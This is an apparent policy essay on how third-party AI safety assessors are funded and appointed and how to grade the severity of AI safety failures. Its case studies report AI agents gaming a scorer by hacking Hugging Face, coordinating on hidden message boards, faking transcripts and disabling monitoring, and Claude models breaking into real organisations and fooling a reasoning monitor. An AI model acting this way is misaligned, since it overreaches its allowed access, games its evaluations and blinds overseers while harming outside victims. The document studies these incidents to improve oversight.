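Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have invented numbers, which is far cruder than anything known about AI assessors. Studies of bond ratings offer a closer comparison, because rating a bond takes expert judgment. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them, and rose to match Moody's once issuers were paying. The rise was limited to bonds that promised higher fees, where the agency gains most from a generous rating, and bonds of lower credit quality, where the issuer most wants one.

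Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before, so higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. But two other studies that Duflo and colleagues summarise also point towards bias. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of complex packages of debt. An internal surveillance team judged the debt more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their ratings predicted later downgrades.

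Big brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check for problems such as child labour or blocked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits in *Monitoring global supply chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. These are correlations, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways. Still, the result on payment agrees with the evidence from Gujarat and from bond ratings, which come from different industries.

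### What carries over to frontier AI

The direction of these effects probably carries over, but their size may not. Some of the remedies would also be harder to apply.

In the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the first year and 34 in the second, all certified to take the same standard measurements. Frontier AI has only a handful of experienced assessors, and they specialise. A lottery that sent SecureBio to look for scheming models, or Apollo to judge biological weapons risks, would waste their expertise. The shortage may last because few people have both technical and governance expertise, and developers often lure those who do with lucrative offers, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage told Kahn that teams combining people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits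 and universities could fill the gap.

There are also few frontier developers, which makes assessors more dependent on each one. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant as a client had hundreds of others to work for, but an AI assessor that offends one of the five or six leading developers may lose access to a large share of its field.

A regulator or an independent fund could match assessors to developers by expertise instead of by lottery, and the developer still couldn't pick a lenient assessor. Paying assessors a flat fee from a central source would be easy to copy.

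Back-checks would work for some findings. A second team could rerun a dangerous-capability test, recount incidents, or reread a random sample of the transcripts the first team had cleared. It could not verify a judgment that the risk of catastrophe is "low" by measurement, the way the colleges could measure the particles in a chimney. Even so, assessors who expect a second team to check their facts have less room to reach a comfortable conclusion, since the conclusion has to fit those facts.

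Rotation is a popular remedy, and Koivula and Tlaie recommend it for assessors who work with a single AI company. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, and a field with so few assessors would soon run out of replacements. The factory study suggests an easier version, in which the same organisation keeps returning but sends different people. A newcomer may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work, so keeping one experienced person on the team and changing the rest would be a reasonable compromise.

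Accurate reports may also have less effect in AI than they did in Gujarat. The regulator there could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and it often imposed penalties, so plants had a strong reason to pollute less once the reports became more accurate. A developer that receives a damaging report under a voluntary agreement may face only embarrassment.

### METR's and Accenture's ties to Anthropic

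METR and Accenture both assess Anthropic from inside, but their work is funded differently. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding embedded assessors are not yet settled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

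According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. By that standard, the joint business group is a bigger problem than the fee. Anthropic could agree a fixed fee in advance and pay it regardless of what Accenture found. But a finding that Claude is unsafe could also hurt the business Accenture shares with Anthropic, and no clause in the evaluation contract can change that. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. Nothing suggests that Accenture has softened a finding, but if it publishes a favourable report, outsiders will have no good way to tell whether the business relationship affected it.

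METR refuses payment from developers, which removes one source of pressure, but it still relies on them for access. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 tests, though METR approved the final text. METR must also raise money elsewhere, and in August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. With that much funding, it could lose a developer's goodwill without financial trouble. Few other assessors are in the same position.

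Donors can also bring biases. Someone who gives money because they fear AI catastrophe may prefer alarming reports, and someone who owns shares in a developer may prefer reassuring ones. AVERI, the think tank that Brundage co-founded to promote auditing, has published its main funders. They include the AI Underwriting Company (a specialist insurer) and Fathom (a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers). AVERI has also received donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. It does not conduct audits, so these gifts cannot influence one directly, but an assessor with similar donors should be just as open about them.

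An assessor should disclose whether the developer paid for the assessment, how much other business the two organisations do together, whether anyone on the assessment team owns shares in the developer or used to work there, and who chose the assessor. Developers could also say which other assessors they considered or turned down.

### Other ways to fund and appoint assessors

The models below differ most in who chooses the assessor, which probably matters at least as much as who pays.

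| Model | Who chooses | Who pays | Main pressures on findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | Developer | Developer | Hope of repeat business; choice of a mild assessor |
| Philanthropy | Assessor and developer, by agreement | Donors | Fear of losing access; donors' views and investments |
| Pooled levy | Independent fund | Developers, by formula | Developers' influence over the fund |
| Insurers | Insurer, or developer with the insurer's approval | Insurer or developer | Little concern for losses the policy excludes |
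| State-licensed verifiers | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | As when the developer pays, but with a licence to lose |
| Government staff | Government | Taxpayers | Politics; developers' consent, unless a law compels access |

Koivula and Tlaie favour a pooled levy. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. Rough cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues suggest that even $10 million would pay for several moderate-assurance audits. The plan has a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. That association grew into the safety-inspection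 organisations known as TÜV.

With a fund, a developer can no longer punish an assessor by hiring someone else. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to set the fund up, and with no law requiring contributions, a company could stop paying after a bad report. The fund would be safer if contributions were compulsory, or if companies committed them for several years at a time.

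Insurers have a different advantage in that they lose money if an assessor misses something. Brundage told Kahn that insurers might require audits before covering AI developers, or before covering large businesses that depend on AI. But *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that insurers struggle to price frontier AI risks because they have no trusted outside assessments. If insurers wait for good audits and assessors wait for insurers to demand them, neither market will grow. Insurers also care mainly about losses they would have to pay for. A policy with a $1 billion limit gives the insurer little reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from the end of civilisation. Koivula and Tlaie think insurance would need strong liability laws behind it because AI risks, unlike car accidents, may be global.

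Government testers such as UK AISI and CAISI don't need a developer's money, but they currently need its permission. Government inspectors also don't always enforce rules well. The High Court of Gujarat created the private audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Government staff may be most useful for checking other assessors' work, as the engineering colleges did, since this takes fewer people than examining every developer from scratch.

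### The FRONTIER Act and California's rules

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed federal proposal, would create two kinds of outside check and have the developer choose the assessor for both. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, and in September it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

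The bill would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. It covers companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have had more than $50 million in revenue. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, a phrase the bill does not define. The phrase plainly covers shareholdings, but it is less clear whether it would cover a joint business group like Accenture's and Anthropic's. The audit report would also have to disclose any conflicts of interest of the staff who worked on it.

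The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would also need an independent verification organisation. These verifiers would hold federal licences and would judge whether a developer's safety framework is good enough and whether the developer follows it. A new official in the Commerce Department would write the detailed conflict-of-interest rules, and applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Each year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on whether the verifiers are actually independent.

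California's governor signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for approving verification organisations. A verifier may accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but again the payment may not depend on the result, and the verifier must not depend on that company for its operations or management. No developer has to hire a verifier. The bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary in the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

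The companion law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which nobody may sell the audits it covers without registering. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. They must also turn down an audit if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This rule is broader than the federal bill's because it covers business relationships, so an assessor with a joint venture would find it harder to satisfy. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the digest of the final law mentions only the ban during the audit.

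The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from placing new third-party auditing duties on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. The effect on California's two laws is less certain because they mainly regulate auditors.

### The case for a licensed market, and Scholl's objection

Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, support the FRONTIER Act because it would create a market for verification. They note that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because companies chose to disclose them, and that most frontier safety experts still work at those companies. They argue that guaranteed demand for verifiers would draw engineers and auditors into independent firms. Fathom adds that competing verifiers could keep improving their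 methods, while the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill for a similar reason, which is that Congress would not have to write technical standards into a law that might soon be out of date.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that verifiers would do the minimum the government demanded and compete for clients on speed and cost. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They too had government approval, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost customers at once. Companies that buy AI models may not insist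 on strictness either. A building's buyer doesn't want it to burn down, but a company buying an AI model may not bear much of the harm if the model contributes to a catastrophe elsewhere.

Scholl was criticising an earlier proposal, in which developers could opt in and gain some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of his objection. The largest developers could not opt out, and verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. The government could order an extra assessment as a kind of back-check on a verifier's findings, though the bill does not require these checks to be random or done by a different verifier. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers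 a good reason to report serious weaknesses, but it may also tempt them to report every trivial one in case it matters later.

Other provisions make Scholl's worry more pressing. Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they had assessed, unless their own wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The government would therefore have to rely mainly on the threat of revoking licences to discipline verifiers, and it might hesitate to carry out that threat. If only two or three organisations held licences, revoking one could leave developers with nobody to hire. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

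Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, and verifiers could still compete on accuracy. Scholl overstates the conflict in arguing that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science. Auditors in Gujarat did not compete for plants under the new system, but in its second year they competed on accuracy because the most accurate half earned more. A regulator could similarly give more assignments to verifiers whose factual findings survived a second team's checks, and to those who found serious problems that others had missed. Judging verifiers this way would be harder than comparing pollution readings, and they might still neglect whatever the checks did not cover. But they would be competing to satisfy the regulator, which wants accurate reports, rather than the developer.

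The FRONTIER Act would need only modest changes to include most of what the Gujarat experiment tested. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would already license the verifiers and collect registration fees from large developers. The changes would have the department also assign a verifier to each of the largest developers, pay the verifier from those fees, and have a second team recheck a random sample of the findings.

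## Judging how serious a single safety failure is

An assessor with good access and secure funding will find more problems than readers can weigh, so each finding needs a severity grade. Even well-informed people can grade the same event very differently. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack and called it "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In its technical report on the hack, OpenAI blamed an "outlier scenario" and a rare combination of events. The two accounts differ partly because Bonta was judging how OpenAI ran its tests, while OpenAI was explaining why its models misbehaved.

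### Five kinds of failure

A grader should first identify what kind of failure a finding describes, because each kind requires different evidence. Several examples in the table involve Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test agents.

| Kind | Meaning | Example | What the grader must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | Someone suffered a loss | OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face | Who lost what, and whether they can recover it |
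| Near miss | A dangerous event began, but luck or a last safeguard prevented the harm | Agents replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory with their own; OpenAI found no sign that any system ran it | What prevented the harm, and how reliably it would do so again |
| Weak safeguard | A protection is missing or does not work, whether or not anything has gone wrong | Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential | What harm could get through, and what else stands in its way |
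| Broken promise | The developer did not do what it had committed to do | Anthropic released a model without first meeting a 2023 commitment | The exact wording, the purpose of the promise, and how openly the developer changed it |
| Missing disclosure | The developer withheld or delayed information that others needed | Companies revealed some agents' breakouts months late | Who could have acted on the information |

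Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", so a grader can now hold the company to that standard.

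A weak safeguard that has hurt nobody may be far more dangerous than a small realised harm, so the kind of failure does not determine the grade. One event can also produce several findings, and each needs its own grade. For example, METR's autumn review of Anthropic reported both a low risk of catastrophe and a warning threshold that the company might have crossed. A single grade for both would have overstated the risk or understated the possible lapse.

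### What financial auditors treat as serious

Accountants separate serious errors from trivial ones mainly by judging whether they are material. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) calls a matter material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would consider it important. For an AI assessment, the equivalent test is whether the finding would change the decision of someone relying on the report.

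SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 describes a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4 per cent. The managers and auditor dismiss the errors because no single item is wrong by more than 5 per cent, a common rule of thumb. The SEC staff reject this reasoning. They accept that a percentage can be a starting point, but say a small error may still be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend or helps managers earn a bonus. Similarly, an error of one percentage point in a dangerous-capability test is usually trivial, but it is material if the correct score would have required the developer to add safeguards before release.

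The staff also warn against offsetting one misstatement with another. If a company materially overstates its revenue, an equal overstatement of its expenses leaves profit unchanged but does not make the accounts accurate. Similarly, a developer's excellent work on biological weapons risks does not make a break-in by its AI agents any less serious. Intent alone does not make a misstatement material, but a deliberate misstatement is evidence that managers thought readers would care about the figure. Hiding an incident is similar evidence that a developer thought people would care about it.

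Materiality is harder to apply to AI audits than to financial audits because the readers differ more. Investors mostly want to know what a company is worth. A report on an AI developer may have to serve a hospital choosing a chatbot, an insurer, and a legislator worried about catastrophe. A flaw that leaks customers' records could change the hospital's decision without affecting the legislator's, so the grader should say which reader and decision they have in mind.

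Financial auditors also grade the checks meant to catch errors, which is closer to what AI assessors do. *AS 2201*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, defines a material weakness as one or more flaws that create a reasonable possibility that a company's controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. Severity depends on how likely an error is and how large it could be, not on whether one has already occurred. Under the same test, an AI developer can't defend a broken monitor by pointing out that nothing bad has happened yet.

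Another safeguard can reduce the severity of a failure only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. An AI grader should also require that the safeguard be running where the failure could occur.

### Nuclear events and legal thresholds

The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were both 7s. A logarithmic scale like this suits AI because the possible harms range from a few hours of lost work to thousands of deaths or worse.

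The nuclear scale also covers events that released no radiation, which it rates by how much protection remained. It caps these events at level 3, no matter how close they came to disaster. The cap stops the public from confusing a near miss with a meltdown, but it would be a poor rule for AI developers. The harms that worry people most have not yet happened, so weak safeguards and near misses are often the only evidence a grader has. The PCAOB has no such cap. By publishing separate estimates of actual and potential harm, a grader can show how serious a near miss was without leading the public to confuse it with a disaster.

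Laws set thresholds too. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The one exception applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

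The Hugging Face hack did not kill or injure anyone, so only the deception category could cover it, and lawyers could dispute whether it does. The agents did try to fake their own records, but mainly to fool an automated scorer.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines by type of incident. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines reflect urgency more than severity, since few people would think a cybersecurity breach worse than a death. A developer would probably have to report the hack within five days under the EU code, even though it may fall outside California's definition.

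A grader should report whether an incident crossed a legal threshold, but should not treat every incident below the threshold as minor, because that would repeat the mistake of the company with the 4 per cent error.

### Why five-point risk matrices mislead

Many organisations grade risks with a matrix. They score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and often multiply the two scores. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that this can rank risks in the wrong order.

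Suppose each likelihood point covers 20 percentage points, so any chance up to 20 per cent scores 1 and a near-certainty scores 5. Severity rises by one point for each tenfold increase in harm, so 10 units of harm score 2 and 10,000 units score 5. Expected harm is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm.

| Risk | Chance | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
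| A | 1% | 10,000 units | 100 units | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| B | 100% | 10 units | 10 units | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| C | 19% | 10,000 units | 1,900 units | 1 × 5 = 5 |

Risk A has ten times the expected harm of risk B but only half the score. Risk C is 19 times as bad as risk A but gets the same score. Cox calls this second fault "range compression". He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent.

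The method works worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. Cox found that it can then do worse than choosing at random. Risks from frontier AI mostly follow this pattern, with frequent small errors and a slight chance of catastrophe.

Part of the problem is that the scores are multiplied. Scores on a tenfold scale are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. Risk A scores 4 for 10,000 units of harm and −2 for a 1 per cent chance, which gives a total of 2, or 100 units. Risk B scores 1 plus 0, which gives a total of 1, or 10 units, so risk A now correctly ranks above risk B. Rounding scores to whole numbers can still cause mistakes, so it is safer to publish the estimates themselves.

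Calculating expected harm doesn't make up for weak evidence about how likely the harm is. If the evidence could only place the chance in risk A between 0.05 and 5 per cent, the expected harm would range from 5 to 500 units, and the grader could not be sure that A was worse than B. The grader should then publish the range and explain which part of it the grade depends on. The PCAOB lets auditors decide that an error is reasonably possible without giving a percentage, and an AI grader may sometimes have to do the same. Expected harm also leaves out whether the damage could be repaired, so the grader should assess reversibility separately.

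### A procedure for grading one finding

The grader should first write the finding in one sentence, say what kind of finding it is, and give the date the grade applies to. Auditors judge controls as of a particular date, and doing the same here would prevent many arguments about whether later repairs should count. The grader then answers six questions.

1. How large was the actual harm, and how large could it plausibly have been? Estimate each to the nearest factor of ten.
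2. How likely is the larger harm over a stated period? Give a range, and say how often the conditions for it arise.
3. Could the victims or the developer undo the harm, and how long would that take?
4. Would another safeguard have stopped it? Count only safeguards that were running at the time and that someone has tested against this kind of failure.
5. Does the same cause exist elsewhere in the company? If so, grade the cause as a separate finding.
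6. What did the developer know, when did it know, and whom did it tell? Grade any concealment separately.

The fourth answer should change the estimate of likelihood, and the grader must be careful not to count it twice. Candour affects how far a grader can trust the evidence, but it should never reduce the grade for the harm. If a company promptly admits to a break-in, it deserves credit for that, but the harm grade should stay the same because the victim has still lost the data.

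A finding is grave if it describes a failure that caused very large or irreversible harm, or that materially raised the chance of it. Irreversible harm counts only if it is large enough to matter to society, since otherwise every leaked password would make a finding grave. A finding is minor if it would not change a reasonable reader's view of the risk. Many findings lie between these two and can be called "significant", a term borrowed from "significant deficiency" in auditing.

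Cox found that different users of a matrix can give opposite ratings to the same risk, and replacing the matrix with six questions will not entirely prevent this. Two people should therefore grade each important finding separately before discussing it. If they still disagree after that, the report should give both grades and identify the question they answered differently.

### The Hugging Face hack

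The actual harm was substantial but limited. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and took production credentials and some internal data. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, but nobody can be certain of recovering every copy of the data.

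The potential harm was much larger. The agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how an automated scorer graded their test, ExploitGym. METR found that they realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined in anyway. If they had believed a hospital or a power company held the same information, it is hard to see what would have stopped them from trying to get it.

The two sides in the lawsuit disagree mainly about likelihood. The combination OpenAI calls rare consisted of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. But none of these conditions was rare inside OpenAI that summer. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model involved to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other notes since May.

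OpenAI also had warnings. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed work, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 8 July the agents built a new message board by another method.

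Bonta's "entirely foreseeable" is too strong a description of the exact route the agents took, which relied on previously unknown software flaws. However, a further breakout of some kind was foreseeable by 5 July at the latest.

OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the attack. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI points out that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In one later experiment, the instructions and software used for ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. These results are relevant to the danger for OpenAI's customers, but they do not make the July failure less serious, because OpenAI was running its tests without those protections.

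OpenAI's record on candour is mixed but fairly good. It disclosed the hack on 21 July, a day after it connected the two investigations, and later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anyone judging the failure should try to resolve one discrepancy. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR and Redwood found that agents had successfully faked small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The two statements may refer to different copies of the logs or to different periods. The finding would be considerably worse if agents could also fool the monitors.

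On this evidence, the harm to Hugging Face was significant, and OpenAI's failure to contain and monitor its agents in July was grave. A careful grader could call the failure significant instead, either because they doubt that these agents could have done very large harm before someone stopped them, or because they are grading OpenAI's position in December, after the repairs. The doubt reflects a real disagreement about potential harm, but graders can resolve the difference in timing by stating which date they are grading.

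In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. A danger is no less serious because several companies share it, though the complaint may be fair as an objection to whom the state chose to sue. Readers also can't learn much from Bonta's count of 80 known incidents, which Reuters quotes, until someone grades how serious each one was. The count may deserve less attention than one item in the lawsuit, OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Even if no harm followed, a grader who used the PCAOB's test could rate this as more serious than many actual break-ins, because other safeguards depend on monitoring.

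### The Claude break-ins during misconfigured tests

The Claude incidents show how much the severity grade for a failure can depend on its cause. On 30 July Anthropic announced that a search of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did.

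Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. A third, internal model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

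At first Anthropic thought these were closer to operational failures, since the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. If that were the whole explanation, disconnecting the tests from the internet would largely solve the problem. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

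The most informative experiments reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident. When researchers edited the transcript to make the simulation less believable, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model had stopped on its own in the real incident, but it continued in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Recklessness in a model is more serious than a misconfigured test because it could appear wherever people use the model.

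The estimated likelihood of a failure depends heavily on which runs are counted. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those Anthropic had searched. But in a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The first figure is probably low because models rarely encountered this kind of situation, while the second probably reflects how one model behaves when it does. To forecast future harm, a grader needs to estimate both how often such situations arise and how models behave in them. Newer models took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, though Anthropic is cautious about applying the simulated results to the real world.

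Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, and filters from one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. But a newer monitor, which reads models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic should treat this as a separate finding, since the same weakness could hide other kinds of misbehaviour.

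Anthropic was unusually candid about the incidents. It disclosed them, corrected its own first explanation, published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. It was much worse at detecting them. Its first search missed the January incident, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, which a misconfiguration cannot explain because UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

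One careful grader could rate Mythos 5's behaviour as significant rather than grave, because the model worked alone, stuck to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. Another could rate it as grave because the model sent malicious software to strangers and treated contrary evidence as an obstacle. The lower rating seems slightly better supported, since the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous and existing filters would have blocked the behaviour. METR's investigation could change that, particularly if it finds similar recklessness in ordinary use.

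### Anthropic's dropped safety-level promise

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, using AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not fully kept this promise.

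Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to the next level, and that the new policy did not set these out in detail. The main version history did not explicitly mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

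No direct harm followed, so the grade depends on the promise's purpose, which was to make Anthropic define the next level of danger before it had a model that might reach it. A company that chooses its warning tests after seeing a model's results can more easily pick ones the model passes. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections, and there is no evidence that it was wrong, so the added risk from this one release was probably small.

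This finding is minor as evidence about risk but significant as evidence about whether Anthropic keeps its promises, because outsiders rely on voluntary commitments when they decide how much regulation a company needs. A more lenient grader could point out that the revision came about seven months before the release and that companies should be free to improve their policies. A stricter one could answer that a change this important belonged in the main version history. Both would have a stronger case with evidence of how many readers noticed the change.

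A promise can also be too vague to grade. In early 2026, critics accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own safety framework, and the company called the wording "ambiguous". Intelligibberish reports that Nathan Calvin, of the policy group Encode, thought this was an excuse for not having followed the plan or updated it before the release. A grader who can't decide between two readings should record the ambiguity as a weak safeguard, because a rule that its own author finds unclear will not restrain anyone very much.

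### When minor failures are symptoms of grave ones

Critics often argue that small lapses deserve attention because they reveal larger problems, and events in the months before the Hugging Face hack seem to support them. On 12 May, an agent that could not open a protein database left a note in Artifactory asking whether another agent could upload the file. In another training task, an agent took full control of its computer to make a social media post show a particular time. The results were trivial, but the agents were already using the methods that later made the attack possible. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

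Hindsight makes such examples look more convincing than they are. After almost any disaster, investigators can find small warnings, but they rarely count similar warnings that came to nothing. Developers also can't tell from a mild failure how serious the problem will become. Anthropic had described milder recklessness and biased reasoning in reports on earlier models, but its pre-release tests did not reveal how severe the behaviour was in Mythos 5.

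A minor failure is good evidence of a serious weakness only if it is much more common among developers that have the weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that one developer in ten has a serious weakness in its monitoring. If 90 per cent of those developers file documents late, but so do 80 per cent of the others, a late document raises the chance of a serious weakness from 10 per cent to only about 11 per cent. Now suppose that 60 per cent of the developers with the weakness have staff who dismiss alarms without finding the cause, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Finding this habit would raise the chance to 40 per cent. Assessors should therefore be much more interested in some minor failures than in others.

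A small failure is the best evidence of a larger risk when the safeguard that failed is also the one that would have to prevent the larger failure. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider flaws affecting the same account together, since they may add up to a material weakness even if each is less severe. A failure that recurs after a repair is also a strong sign, because it suggests that the developer has misunderstood the cause. By that test, OpenAI should have been more worried on 8 July than on 5 July. Deception by senior managers is also informative, however small. The PCAOB treats their fraud as an indicator of material weakness even when the amount is immaterial, presumably because people who override controls for small sums could do it for large ones.

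One failure is weak evidence of another when the two have only the developer in common. For example, a typing error in a safety report reveals very little about whether agents can escape a test environment. Inferring one failure from another is also unfair if the assessor has searched one developer's records far more thoroughly than another's.

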